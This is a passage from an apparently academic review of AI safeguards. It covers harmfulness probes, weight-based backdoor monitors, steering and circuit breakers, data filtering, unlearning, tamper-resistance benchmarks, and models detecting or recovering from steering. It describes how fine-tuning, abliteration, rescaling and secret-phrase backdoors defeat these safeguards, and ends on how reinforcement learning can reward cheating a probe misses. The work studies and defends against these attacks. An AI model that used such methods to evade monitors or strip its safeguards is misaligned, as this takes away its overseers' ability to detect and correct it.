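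A customer who knows about the probe might train the model to evade it. Youstra and colleagues did not test this. Sel and colleagues tried several ways of training a model to evade probes, and none meaningfully reduced detection, but they still consider the robustness of probes an open question. Davies and colleagues describe fine-tuning attacks in which each reply is harmless on its own. Youstra and colleagues did not test their probe on these attacks, and a probe for harmful content may detect nothing in them.

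The same experiments are less encouraging for steering and clamping. Youstra and colleagues fitted a probe, removed its direction from the activations, and fitted another probe to what remained, repeating this until they had 500 directions. Each of the first 100 separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, and some signal remained until about the 300th. An edit along one direction would therefore leave most of this information available to later layers. The model may not use all of it, since a direction can predict a behaviour without causing it. But when the researchers steered along individual directions from this set, the model answered a sample harmful request that it would otherwise have refused.

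### Monitoring what training added to the weights

Training a probe requires examples of what it should detect, and a hostile customer may have taught the model something the provider never thought of. For example, the customer may have added a backdoor, so that a secret phrase makes the model drop its refusals. Without the phrase, the model behaves normally and passes the provider's tests.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for such additions without any examples of them. They subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones:

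$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{original}}$$

Singular value decomposition then breaks the difference into directions, ordered by how much of the change each accounts for. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest directions from each of two weight matrices per layer. While the model runs, their software measures how closely the activations align with each of these weight-derived directions and records the lowest and highest values in normal use. A later value outside that range raises an alarm.

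The method was tested on nine kinds of backdoored model. It detected between 56% and 100% of requests containing the secret phrase, and flagged about 1% or fewer of the harmless questions in a standard test. It was more reliable on models trained with LoRA than on those where training changed all the weights, and more reliable for secret phrases than for broader changes. On models trained to forget a subject, it detected between 36% and 95% of questions about that subject.

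With *t* directions, the false alarm rate after *n* normal requests is at most about 2*t*/*n*. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so after 100,000 requests the limit is about 2.6%. This limit assumes that later requests resemble the earlier ones. Fine-tuning teaches an honest customer's model something new, so ordinary use could raise alarms if the provider recorded the normal range on general conversations.

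The range also widens after each alarm to include the new value, so a second use of the same phrase may not raise an alarm. The provider therefore has to act on the first one. It should also record the initial range using its own prompts, because a customer who used the phrase during recording would make it count as normal.

All these tests used open-weight models. A provider that fine-tunes its own model could also apply the method because it has the weights from before and after fine-tuning, but an outside evaluator with only API access could not.

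### Restoring refusals with a steering vector

If fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals, the provider can try to repair the model instead of only monitoring it. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, do this with the refusal direction of the original model. Their method, SPECTRA, edits the weights once after training. The effect on a layer's output *h* is the same as steering it by an amount that depends on *h*:

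$$h' = h + \alpha\,(r \cdot \Pi h)\,r$$

Here *r* is the refusal direction, α sets the strength, and Π keeps only the part of *h* that lies in the directions most active on harmful requests. If that part has a component of 10 along *r* and α is 0.2, the edit adds 2. SPECTRA therefore amplifies whatever refusal signal the layer already produces, and it has no effect if there is none.

Chhabra and colleagues tested the repair on five versions of Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 2 9B that others had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. The table gives attack success rates before and after the repair, as percentages. The first column covers harmful requests from the model's own field. The other two cover automated jailbreaks, one that uses the model's internals and one that only sends prompts.

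| Model | Harmful requests in its field | Jailbreak using internals | Jailbreak using prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 28.8 → 11.6 | 31 → 6 | 22 → 0 |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0 → 6.5 | 66 → 43 | 58 → 0 |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.5 → 7.1 | 62 → 47 | 28 → 0 |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 20.0 → 5.4 | 36 → 0 | 36 → 0 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8 → 7.0 | 66 → 1 | 8 → 10 |

The finance version of Gemma shows how much safety a model can lose in specialist training and how much a repair can recover. The jailbreak that used the model's internals still succeeded more than 40% of the time against two of the three Llama 2 versions. Refusals of harmless instructions rose by at most 1.3 percentage points, but those instructions came from a general collection, which is an easier test than harmless questions that sound dangerous.

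Chhabra and colleagues also tried refitting the direction to the fine-tuned model, but this worked less well than keeping the original. In a simpler version of the method on the medical Llama 2, the original direction cut the success rate of the jailbreak that used internals from 31% to 4%, while the refitted direction at the same layer cut it only to 25%. The original direction also better distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones at the point where the reply begins. Because this result comes from one model, it shows only that refitting does not always improve the direction.

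None of the five models came from a customer trying to remove refusals. Such a customer might weaken the refusal signal so much that SPECTRA has little left to amplify.

### Adding the vector during training

Preventative steering acts earlier, during training. The provider adds the vector for an unwanted trait to the model's activations, then removes it when training ends. This removes the training pressure to learn the trait, because the vector already supplies it.

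Suppose a customer's training examples flatter the user, and imitating them requires a component of 5 along the sycophancy direction. The model starts at 1, so training would normally change the weights until they supply the other 4. If the provider adds a vector that supplies 3 during training, the weights need to supply only 1 more. After the provider removes the vector, the component is 2 instead of 5.

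Runjin Chen and Arditi recommended the method in 2025 because it preserved scores on MMLU, but they did not test refusals. Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested them in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026). They fine-tuned three models on data that teaches either sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts), with vectors of increasing strength. The table shows the results for the hallucination data, with success rates for harmful requests from HarmBench.

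| Model | Attack success without the vector | Attack success at the highest strength | Hallucination score at the highest strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Without the vector, trait scores after training were between 89% and 100%. The vector therefore did much more to preserve refusals than to prevent hallucination, which was its purpose. Much of the improvement probably consists of avoiding damage, because the hallucination data made the models far more willing to answer harmful requests than the sycophancy data did. Li and colleagues audited steering vectors and found that many trait vectors point partly against the refusal direction. If the hallucination vector does too, adding it during training would also keep the weights from changing in ways that reduce refusals.

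The results for sycophancy were mixed. On Llama, the success rate on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with the unsafe requests in XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. On the larger Qwen model, the HarmBench success rate did not change, but compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. MMLU scores barely changed in any of these tests, so they would not have revealed the increases in harmful compliance. Each result comes from a single training run, and the smaller differences may be due to chance.

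Preventative steering has a gap as a defence against a hostile customer, because the provider has to know in advance which trait the data will teach. It suits a provider that can see an honest customer's data and wants to limit a side effect of fine-tuning on it.

### Would refitting after each training job be enough?

The simplest refit changes only the threshold. The provider runs stored harmless prompts through the new model and sets the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of them. Shire and Kim needed 1,000 prompts and no labels. In their tests on new model releases, this brought the false alarm rate back to within about 2% of its target. Detection mostly improved or stayed close to its level before the update, but with the new threshold the probe still caught only 35% to 72% of harmful requests, depending on the model and dataset.

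If training has also changed how the scores rank requests, the provider needs Duan's label-free map or a new probe. The provider still needs to check the threshold after applying the map. In Shire and Kim's nine fine-tuning runs, one version of the map left the false alarm rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 every time, and another did so three times.

To train a new probe, the provider can run its existing labelled examples through the new model. More examples seem to help a great deal. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports an error of 0.14 to 0.16 for probes trained on 1,000 labels on versions of OLMo-3 7B, and 0.036 for a probe trained on a million labels on Qwen3.5-27B. Some of that difference must come from the models, since the second is larger. Once the examples are labelled, each new probe takes mainly computing time, and a provider could automate the work even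 for customers who retrain every few hours.

Choosing the harmless prompts is harder. Stored prompts may look nothing like a specialist customer's requests, so a threshold set on them could be wrong for that customer. The customer's own traffic would be more representative, but the customer controls it. Shire and Kim tested a method that resets the threshold from live traffic. When the share of harmful requests rose from 1% before an update to 5% after it, the method treated the increase as normal, and the probe caught only 21% to 32% of harmful requests. Stored prompts are safer only if no attacker can change them. Replacing 1% of them with well-chosen harmful prompts reduced detection to below 2%.

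Refitting a probe can recover a signal that fine-tuning has moved, even when the model was trained directly against the probe. In *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, models trained against a fixed probe learned to shift their activations past its boundary and kept producing harmful answers. A refitted linear probe could still detect harmfulness, and using probes that were updated throughout training substantially reduced harmful answers.

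Shire and Kim also tested an attacker who controls the new weights directly, which a customer who supplies only data cannot do. The attacker tried to hide one category of harm at a time while leaving everything else unchanged. This worked in three of five attempts for one of the three categories. The change didn't show up in the AUROC or in an estimate of the false alarm rate, but it did show up in tests on a secret set of labelled harmful prompts covering each category. Such a test covers only the categories the provider thought to include, and with 50 prompts in a category, a measured detection rate of 90% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

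A backdoor is the hardest case for refitting, because the provider can refit a monitor only to activations that its own prompts produce. Shire and Kim cite earlier work in which fine-tuned models still evaded monitors refitted to their normal activations, and other work in which a secret phrase switched the evasion on. A provider that doesn't know the phrase can't produce the activations it triggers, however many examples it has. Zhong and Raghunathan's weight monitor doesn't need the phrase, but in its worst case it missed 44% of requests containing a secret phrase.

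## Experiments with people who hold the weights

A provider that fine-tunes a model for a customer still decides what runs alongside it, but once a developer publishes the weights, whoever downloads them decides. The developer can also publish steering, clamping or halting code, but the downloader needs no skill to leave it out. If they do, the first of the four conditions fails without any attack, so an experiment has nothing to measure.

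Developers can write some edits into the weights. For example, adding the same vector at every token is the same as adding a constant to one layer's output, so the edit would remain after a download. But anyone who downloads the model can subtract the constant. Against this adversary, researchers can only test how much work it takes to undo a change in the weights, such as a trained-in circuit breaker, or to teach the model something its developers kept out of its training.

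### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Circuit breakers act on a model that has already learned dangerous information. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the model from learning it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on all the data and others on a version without documents related to biological weapons.

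The filter started with a list of specialist terms, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 biology documents. It flagged any document with at least two of the terms. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. A milder version used a small text classifier to restore some of them in the last phase of training. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

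The researchers measured what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is relevant to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Random guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The unfiltered model had reached only slightly more, 50%, when they stopped training it. They therefore relied on two stricter versions of the test. One kept only the 868 questions that other models could not guess from the options alone. The other hid the options and compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer.

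The filtered models did no better than chance when the options were hidden. Circuit breakers suppressed the knowledge somewhat better than filtering did with the options visible. Neither method noticeably harmed the models' other abilities.

The filtered models withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as the models with circuit breakers. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 305 million tokens of the biology text that the filter was meant to exclude, which took 10,000 steps and about 17 hours on two high-end processors. The filtered models still scored low at the end.

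The circuit breakers also failed quickly when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, which had no effect on the filtered models. This is probably because a circuit breaker suppresses knowledge that is still in the weights. Almost any further training can weaken that suppression, but encyclopaedia articles can't teach a filtered model virology that it never learned.

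Circuit breakers did better when the attacker supplied the knowledge. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well, because they could read the answer. The models with circuit breakers failed even with the answer in front of them. This suggested combining the two methods:

| Attack | Filtering | Circuit breakers | Both |
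|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on biology text | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Fine-tuning, then answer supplied | Weak | Weak | Weak |

The combination also resisted attacks that put example questions and answers in the prompt, and attacks on the activations. But the last row is the relevant one for a determined attacker, because the same person can do both.

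O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right paper and give it to the model could also read it themselves, so the model may add little. That argument is reasonable for a single fact in one abstract, but it is less reassuring for a model that can combine many papers into a plan. The experiments did not test whether these small models can do that.

The researchers also tried to teach the models false biology by adding rewritten documents with deliberate errors to the training data, but the models' scores often went up instead of down. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

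Filtering can only help where the harm depends on specialised knowledge. A model that can write a persuasive business email can also write a fraudulent one, and filtering by a list of terms would not remove that ability without ruining the model.

### The dispute over what the filtered models resist

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues argued in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026) that the apparent resistance comes from how the weights happen to be scaled. Two models can give identical answers to every input and still learn at very different speeds.

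A model with two weights shows why. Suppose it multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, so that only the product *ab* affects the output. Ordinary training (gradient descent) changes each weight in proportion to the other one. If η is the learning rate and *g* is the slope of the loss with respect to the product, one small step changes the product by about

$$\Delta(ab) \approx -\eta\,(a^2 + b^2)\,g$$

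With *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, the sum of squares is 2. With *a* = 8 and *b* = 1/8, the product is still 1 and the model behaves exactly as before, but the sum is about 64. The second version starts out learning 32 times as fast.

Transformers contain pairs of weight matrices that can be rescaled against each other in this way. Rosati and colleagues did this to O'Brien and colleagues' models, speeding up the filtered one and slowing down the unfiltered one. They then fine-tuned each version on WMDP-Bio for 293 steps. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs and the median speed.

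| Model | Accuracy on training examples | Accuracy on new examples | Steps to reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, slowed down | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, sped up | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

The slowed model had been trained on all the dangerous text but looked more tamper-resistant than the filtered one. The sped-up filtered model learned its training examples as well as the unfiltered model did. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may contribute little or nothing to tamper resistance once scaling is taken into account.

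The experiment does not quite support that. Its 293 steps are about 3% of the 10,000 in the original attack, so it shows which model is ahead early on, not whether the filtered model would eventually catch up. On new examples, which test knowledge better than memorised ones, the sped-up filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one. With only three runs and a standard deviation of five points, that gap could be due to chance or to the missing biology. The tests also used plain gradient descent, so the effect of rescaling on other training methods needs separate analysis.

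The critique does show that the number of steps an attack needs is a poor measure of what a model knows. A developer could make a model look tamper-resistant by rescaling it, and an attacker could reverse the rescaling with almost no effort. A fair test therefore has to let the attacker rescale the model first.

To prove a more general point about safeguards that remove a capability, Rosati and colleagues also construct a simple model whose output contains no information about the right answer, but which recovers completely after one training step. Only the final stage has been blanked out, so everything needed to compute the answer is intact, and one step reconnects it. No test of the output could distinguish this model from one that lacks the capability.

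### Twenty-one models under attack

Developers of tamper-resistant models have usually tested them with their own attacks. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that papers often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers break the best defences within several hundred. *TamperBench* applies the same nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. Some of these attacks fine-tune the model on harmful examples, one changes its input vectors, and two fine-tune it only on harmless data.

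For each combination of model and attack, the researchers searched through 40 settings. They kept the most harmful result that reduced the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. Without this limit, the search could produce models that complied with every request but were useless. Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score, for example, fell from 59% to 18% when the search optimized only for harmfulness.

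Every model was badly vulnerable to at least one attack. On StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1, each model's worst result was above 0.74, and unprotected models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Larger models were no safer. In a smaller test, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after fine-tuning on harmful examples, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

Five of the 21 were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences, including the original circuit breakers. Another of the five, CRL, extends the circuit breaker method and averaged 0.85 across the malicious attacks, the same as the undefended model. It helped a little against harmless fine-tuning, averaging 0.26 instead of 0.35. A defence called TAR, which trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, lowered the worst result by 0.12, but it reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score from about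 45% to 18% before any attack.

Hossain and colleagues also tested a weaker attack, fine-tuning limited to 64 steps with only 2% harmful examples, and adjusted two defences specifically to resist it. One of them, Booster, reduced the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. When the researchers removed the limits on the attack, the harmfulness score was at least 0.82 with every version of both defences. These defences may protect against careless fine-tuning on data with a few bad examples, but not against someone deliberately trying to remove the defences.

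### Cheaper attacks on safeguards against fine-tuning

An attacker who wants harmful answers may not need to fine-tune the model. TAR is designed to stop attackers who train the model, as is SEAM, which makes harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested both defenses against two well-known kinds of tampering that involve no training. One tampers with the model's internals to suppress refusals, and the other controls how its reply begins. Anyone with the weights has the access needed for both.

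The first kind was much more effective than the other on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests in each of three collections that the model answered before and after the first kind was applied.

| Safeguard | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13 → 85 | 5 → 97 | 7 → 97 |
| SEAM | 2 → 73 | 0 → 96 | 1 → 93 |
| TAR | 5 → 26 | 4 → 62 | 29 → 33 |

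SEAM improved the model's behaviour before the attack but had almost no effect after it. TAR seems to have resisted the attack better, but the paper's figures for it conflict. A second set of results for the same attack gives 77% on HarmBench and 68% on AdvBench. TAR again greatly reduced the model's general ability, lowering its MMLU score from 68% to 47%.

In these rates, a request counts as answered if any of up to 96 variants of the attack worked. This favors the attacker only slightly, because ten variants chosen in advance achieved about 85% of the full effect.

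As a remedy, Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), named after the attack on refusals. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates the attack and adjusts the weights so that the attacked model becomes worse at producing harmful text. The gain is 10% to 20% according to the paper's summary, which matches the results for adding ART to SEAM or TAR, where the attack's success rate fell by 16 to 21 points. On models with no other safeguard, the success rate fell further, from 99% to 65% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 93% to 49% on Gemma 3 1B.

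ART alone did nothing against fine-tuning, which still succeeded 77% of the time. Against the best combination, TAR with ART, 43% of fine-tuning attacks and 67% of attacks on refusals succeeded. ART also made Gemma refuse 11% of harmless instructions, up from none. ART makes tampering somewhat less effective, but an attacker who can try again on their own computer will still get most of what they ask for.

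*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports the same weakness in three other models, including a small one whose developers had built in safety during pretraining. Harmful answers rose substantially under tampering that did not change the weights. This result doesn't contradict that of O'Brien and colleagues, because they removed one narrow body of knowledge, while safety pretraining tries to shape a model's general behavior. But it does mean that changing the pretraining data doesn't guarantee protection by itself.

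### Hidden knowledge and removed knowledge

These attacks succeed because the safeguards leave the harmful knowledge in the weights. Unlearning is meant to fix this by making a trained model forget a subject while keeping everything else. In 2024, Deeb and Roger proposed a test of whether it does. An attacker trains the model on some of the facts it was supposed to forget, and the test checks whether the model recovers other forgotten facts that can't be inferred from those. If it does, the other facts must still have been in the weights.

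In November 2026, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic's fellows programme published a way to check a model's internals. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), they examined 23 public versions of models made to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge. On a standard test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, the models' scores had fallen towards chance, as intended. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the possible answers. Of the 23 models, 14 still gave the correct answer the highest probability for most of the questions that the original model had got right.

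The unlearning methods with the best scores on the standard test made certain neurons respond 20 to 100 times more strongly to text about cybersecurity, which added noise that spoiled the answer. With other methods, the model seemed to work out the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end. Inc. Russia reports that changing a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons partly restored the lost knowledge. Changing randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

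The switch resembles a circuit breaker trained into the model. That would explain why circuit breakers resisted questions with the answer supplied but failed so quickly under fine-tuning.

The figure of 14 in 23 counts versions of models, not methods, and several versions can share a method. It also doesn't measure danger. As Infobae notes, the study did not test whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack, and ranking the right answer first among a few options is much easier than explaining how to do something. The other nine models passed one more test than the rest, but that doesn't show they had truly forgotten.

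Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, suspect that unlearned knowledge comes back partly because existing methods don't edit the embeddings, and they propose editing those too. Shone and Dunlap suggest that a trained model may be unable to forget a subject completely, because the knowledge is entangled with other things the model needs, and that developers should keep that knowledge separate from the start.

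Anthropic has published an early method called GRAM, which collects dual-use knowledge in removable modules during training. A developer could then release the weights without the modules and keep the modules for trusted users. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any Claude model or tested it at the scale of leading models, and its tests measured only how well the models predict text. Some dangerous knowledge may also be too entangled with general knowledge for GRAM or data filtering to separate.

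### Experts, casual users and hosting companies

Removable interventions don't stop an expert who wants a model without safeguards, and trained-in ones delay the expert by hours or days at most. Filtering may be an exception, if the missing knowledge is hard to find elsewhere. The expert also has to succeed only once. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of attacker, from ordinary users with ready-made tools to organisations with resources like the developer's own. They warn that the levels can't be considered separately, since a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.

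A casual downloader installs a model in a ready-made app and uses it without modifying it. A trained-in circuit breaker works on this person much as it does on users of a served model, and most people who get a refusal will not edit the weights. But they might download a different version, and honest users have a reason to do so if the circuit breaker often makes the model refuse harmless questions. A probe or clamp works on casual users only if the app's developer includes it and turns it on by default.

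Companies that adapt a model for their own use can remove a safeguard without noticing. O'Brien and colleagues' circuit breakers failed after fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles, and an honest company's data could easily have the same effect. Such a company should test the safeguards again after fine-tuning. It may also get more from a probe than from a circuit breaker, because it can refit a probe to the new model but would have to train a circuit breaker in again.

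Removable interventions are most useful to a hosting company that wants to comply with the law or with the developer's terms. Such a company serves an open-weight model to customers who don't handle the weights themselves, so the first two conditions hold against those customers just as they do for a developer that serves its own model. Tse and colleagues note that running the largest open-weight models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Many people who use those models will therefore have to go through a host, and the larger the model, the more of its users a host's probe can cover.

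A developer could make it much easier for hosts to use a probe by publishing one with the weights, along with the prompts needed to reset its threshold. Duan's tests suggest that hosts serving fine-tuned versions would often have to repair the probe first. These measures don't reduce what a determined attacker can do with the weights, and if one host is careful, an attacker can look for another that isn't.

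### How policy treats safeguards on open weights

The framework by Tse and colleagues is one of the most detailed policy proposals for open-weight models. Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, wrote it with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models and so has an interest in keeping such releases possible. Tse and colleagues describe add-on safeguards as trivial to disable for anyone with the weights, but still recommend them because they help to prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated attackers and give other developers something to build on. Their examples are separate models that screen text, but the same reasoning applies to a published probe.

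The framework rates filtering more highly, describing it as one of the most durable defences available. That rating relies partly on *Deep Ignorance*, so Rosati and colleagues' critique is a reason to trust that rating less. The framework also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which describes tamper-resistant training as promising but so far hard to achieve robustly.

Because safeguards are so easy to remove, the framework recommends judging an open-weight model by the most dangerous thing a well-resourced attacker could get out of it. A level of ability that would be acceptable in a served model, where the provider can monitor and ban users, may be too high for open release. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones:

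- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards, and the developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with further measures, such as staged release, access for vetted researchers, or an API while the developer evaluates whether to publish.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release.

Z.AI's GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of a staged release. Vetted security partners tested it first, then the company opened broader access, including through an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. During the earlier stages, the developer could have used any of the runtime interventions. Publishing the weights is irreversible, so those stages are also the developer's last chance to learn how people misuse the model and act on it.

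Under the framework, the platforms that distribute and host models should check who their customers are and monitor use after release. That is consistent with the case for giving hosts a working probe. But platforms have trouble enforcing even written conditions, since restrictions on the original model often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy. European rules treat a company that significantly changes a model as the provider of a new one, with a provider's obligations. It is still unsettled who is responsible when an anonymous user removes the safeguards and somebody else misuses the result.

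## Experiments in which the model itself resists

When the harmful aim is the model's own, an intervention has to suppress something the model would do without an attacker prompting it. The provider still runs the steering code or the probe, so the first two of the four conditions hold unless the model gains access to the machines it runs on, but the other two conditions may not hold.

Researchers have mostly studied parts of this problem in models with no hidden aim. They have tested whether a model can detect edits to its activations, whether it can recover while an edit is still running, and whether training can teach it to compute the same thing in a way the intervention misses. So far, the evidence that training can teach a model to evade an intervention is much stronger than the evidence that models can resist an edit.

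### Noticing an edit

Steering changes the activations that later layers read, so those layers could in principle detect it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, estimate how easy this should be with a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \alpha \sqrt{v^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} v}$$

Here *v* is the steering vector, α is its strength, and Σ describes how activations normally vary between prompts. The ratio compares the edit with ordinary variation in the same direction. If activations normally vary along *v* with a standard deviation of 2, an edit that moves them by 1 has a ratio of 0.5 and is hard to distinguish from a change of topic. An edit that moves them by 8 has a ratio of 4 and stands out.

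Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to report whether someone had injected a vector for a concept, such as London, and to name the concept. They tested the models on 121 concepts not in the training data. Before training, no model reported more than 8.1% of the injections. Afterwards, Qwen2.5 32B reported 95.5% of them and named the right concept 71.2% of the time, while Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3%. None of the models reported an injection when there wasn't one. Detection on Gemma 2 9B rose from 0% at strength 0.5 to 94% at strength 2, the kind of sharp threshold that the formula predicts.

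The models had learned to recognise vectors made by subtracting average activations. They also detected vectors made by other methods if these pointed in a similar direction, but they detected almost none that pointed in other directions.

Noticing the edit did not help the models resist it. In a second test, Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of the models towards a particular wrong answer to each of 150 factual questions. The table shows how often the steering succeeded.

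| Model | Original model | After detection training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.2% | 28.6% |

The original models look more resistant partly because strong steering often made them write nonsense, which did not count as giving the wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the answer they were steered towards. Even without steering, the training raised Qwen2.5 32B's compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23% and lowered Gemma's MMLU score from 73.9% to 51.1%.

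The experiment therefore shows only that a model can report an edit without being able to counteract it, not that awareness makes a model easier to steer. Fonseca Rivera and Africa think the signal behind the report never feeds back into the computation that produces the answer. But they trained the models only to report edits. A model trained to answer correctly despite an edit might learn to do so, but none of these experiments included such training.

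### Recovering from an edit

Some models recover from steering without being trained to, though rarely. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards unrelated ones. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability and steered it towards body positions. It first wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. The second attempt was mostly about probability, although the steering was still on.

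Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of about 4,900 steered answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved on their first attempts less than 1% of the time. No model restarted in 7,892 answers without steering. The counts include only restarts that the model put into words, so they miss any silent recoveries.

This could mean that the model monitors its own activations, or that it detects from its own text that it is off topic. McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings of steered answers to the same model with steering switched off, as if it had written them itself. The unsteered model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for a comparable steered model. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering. The text alone is enough to trigger a restart, and steering interferes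 with the process.

The improvement after the restart is harder to explain. McKenzie and colleagues scored how well steered text stayed on topic. The text scored 8.7 with nothing before it and 30.4 after an on-topic passage of matching length, written without steering. The model's own text after a restart scored 54.5. Recent on-topic text therefore explains about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction, which could be a better reminder than an ordinary passage, or from something inside the model that counteracts the edit.

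There is some evidence that specific components of the model's activations contribute to its recoveries. Twenty-six components differed between answers that matched their question and answers that didn't. Setting these components to zero reduced successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%, while setting random components to zero did not reduce them. Adding a sentence to the prompt that told the model to stop and get back on track if it went off the subject had a much larger effect, raising successful recoveries to 14.8%.

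This result may not carry over to safety interventions, because the steering pushed the model towards irrelevant subjects, which made the mistake easy to see in the text. Steering towards honesty or refusal produces text that still fits the question, so an ordinary model has no obvious reason to start again. A model with its own aim might treat an honest answer as a mistake and start again, but McKenzie and colleagues did not test steering on anything relevant to safety.

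### Are larger models harder to steer?

Llama 3.3 70B was the largest of the five models and the only one to recover at a noticeable rate, so steering might stop working as models grow. The blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues for this with a small test on Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models. Its author had Claude build a steering vector for the word "owl" and apply it while asking the models what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon). Claude also gave the steered models five simple programming questions to find the steering strength at which they could no longer function.

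Small models could still program at a range of intervention strengths that made them say "owl". The larger models had no such range because they became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. Two more questions, tried only on the three smallest models, showed the same trend.

The evidence is limited to three factual questions in one family of models. The author suspects that a false fact is harder to impose on larger models mostly because they have more redundant ways of recalling the true one, which has little to do with resisting an edit. Commenters pointed out that this was the simplest kind of steering and suggested editing more layers. One of them had tried a different method on Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion parameters and seen no clear limit.

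Other experiments also suggest that size alone doesn't determine whether a model resists steering. Activation capping worked on Llama 3.3 70B, the same model that sometimes recovers from steering, and CounterSteer worked on a model with about 106 billion parameters. These edits changed how the models behaved but didn't require them to contradict a fact they had learned well. The *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* result is a good reason to repeat such tests on bigger models, since the leading commercial ones are far larger than any of these.

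### Why it matters when the intervention is switched on

An edit that developers add only after training can't influence the weights. Training never rewarded the model for getting around the edit, so any resistance is a side effect of something else, such as a general tendency to correct off-topic text. Ordinary training can still move a concept to where an old probe no longer detects it, as Duan's fine-tuning experiments showed, but nothing in that training specifically favors evading the probe.

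This changes if the intervention is active during training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. Suppose a model can get an average reward of 0.6 by honest work and 1.0 by cheating, and developers subtract a probe's score from the reward. The probe scores honest work 0 and most cheating 0.8, but misses one kind of cheating completely.

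| What the model does | Reward without the probe | Reward with the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cheating that the probe detects | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Cheating that the probe misses | 1.0 | 1.0 |

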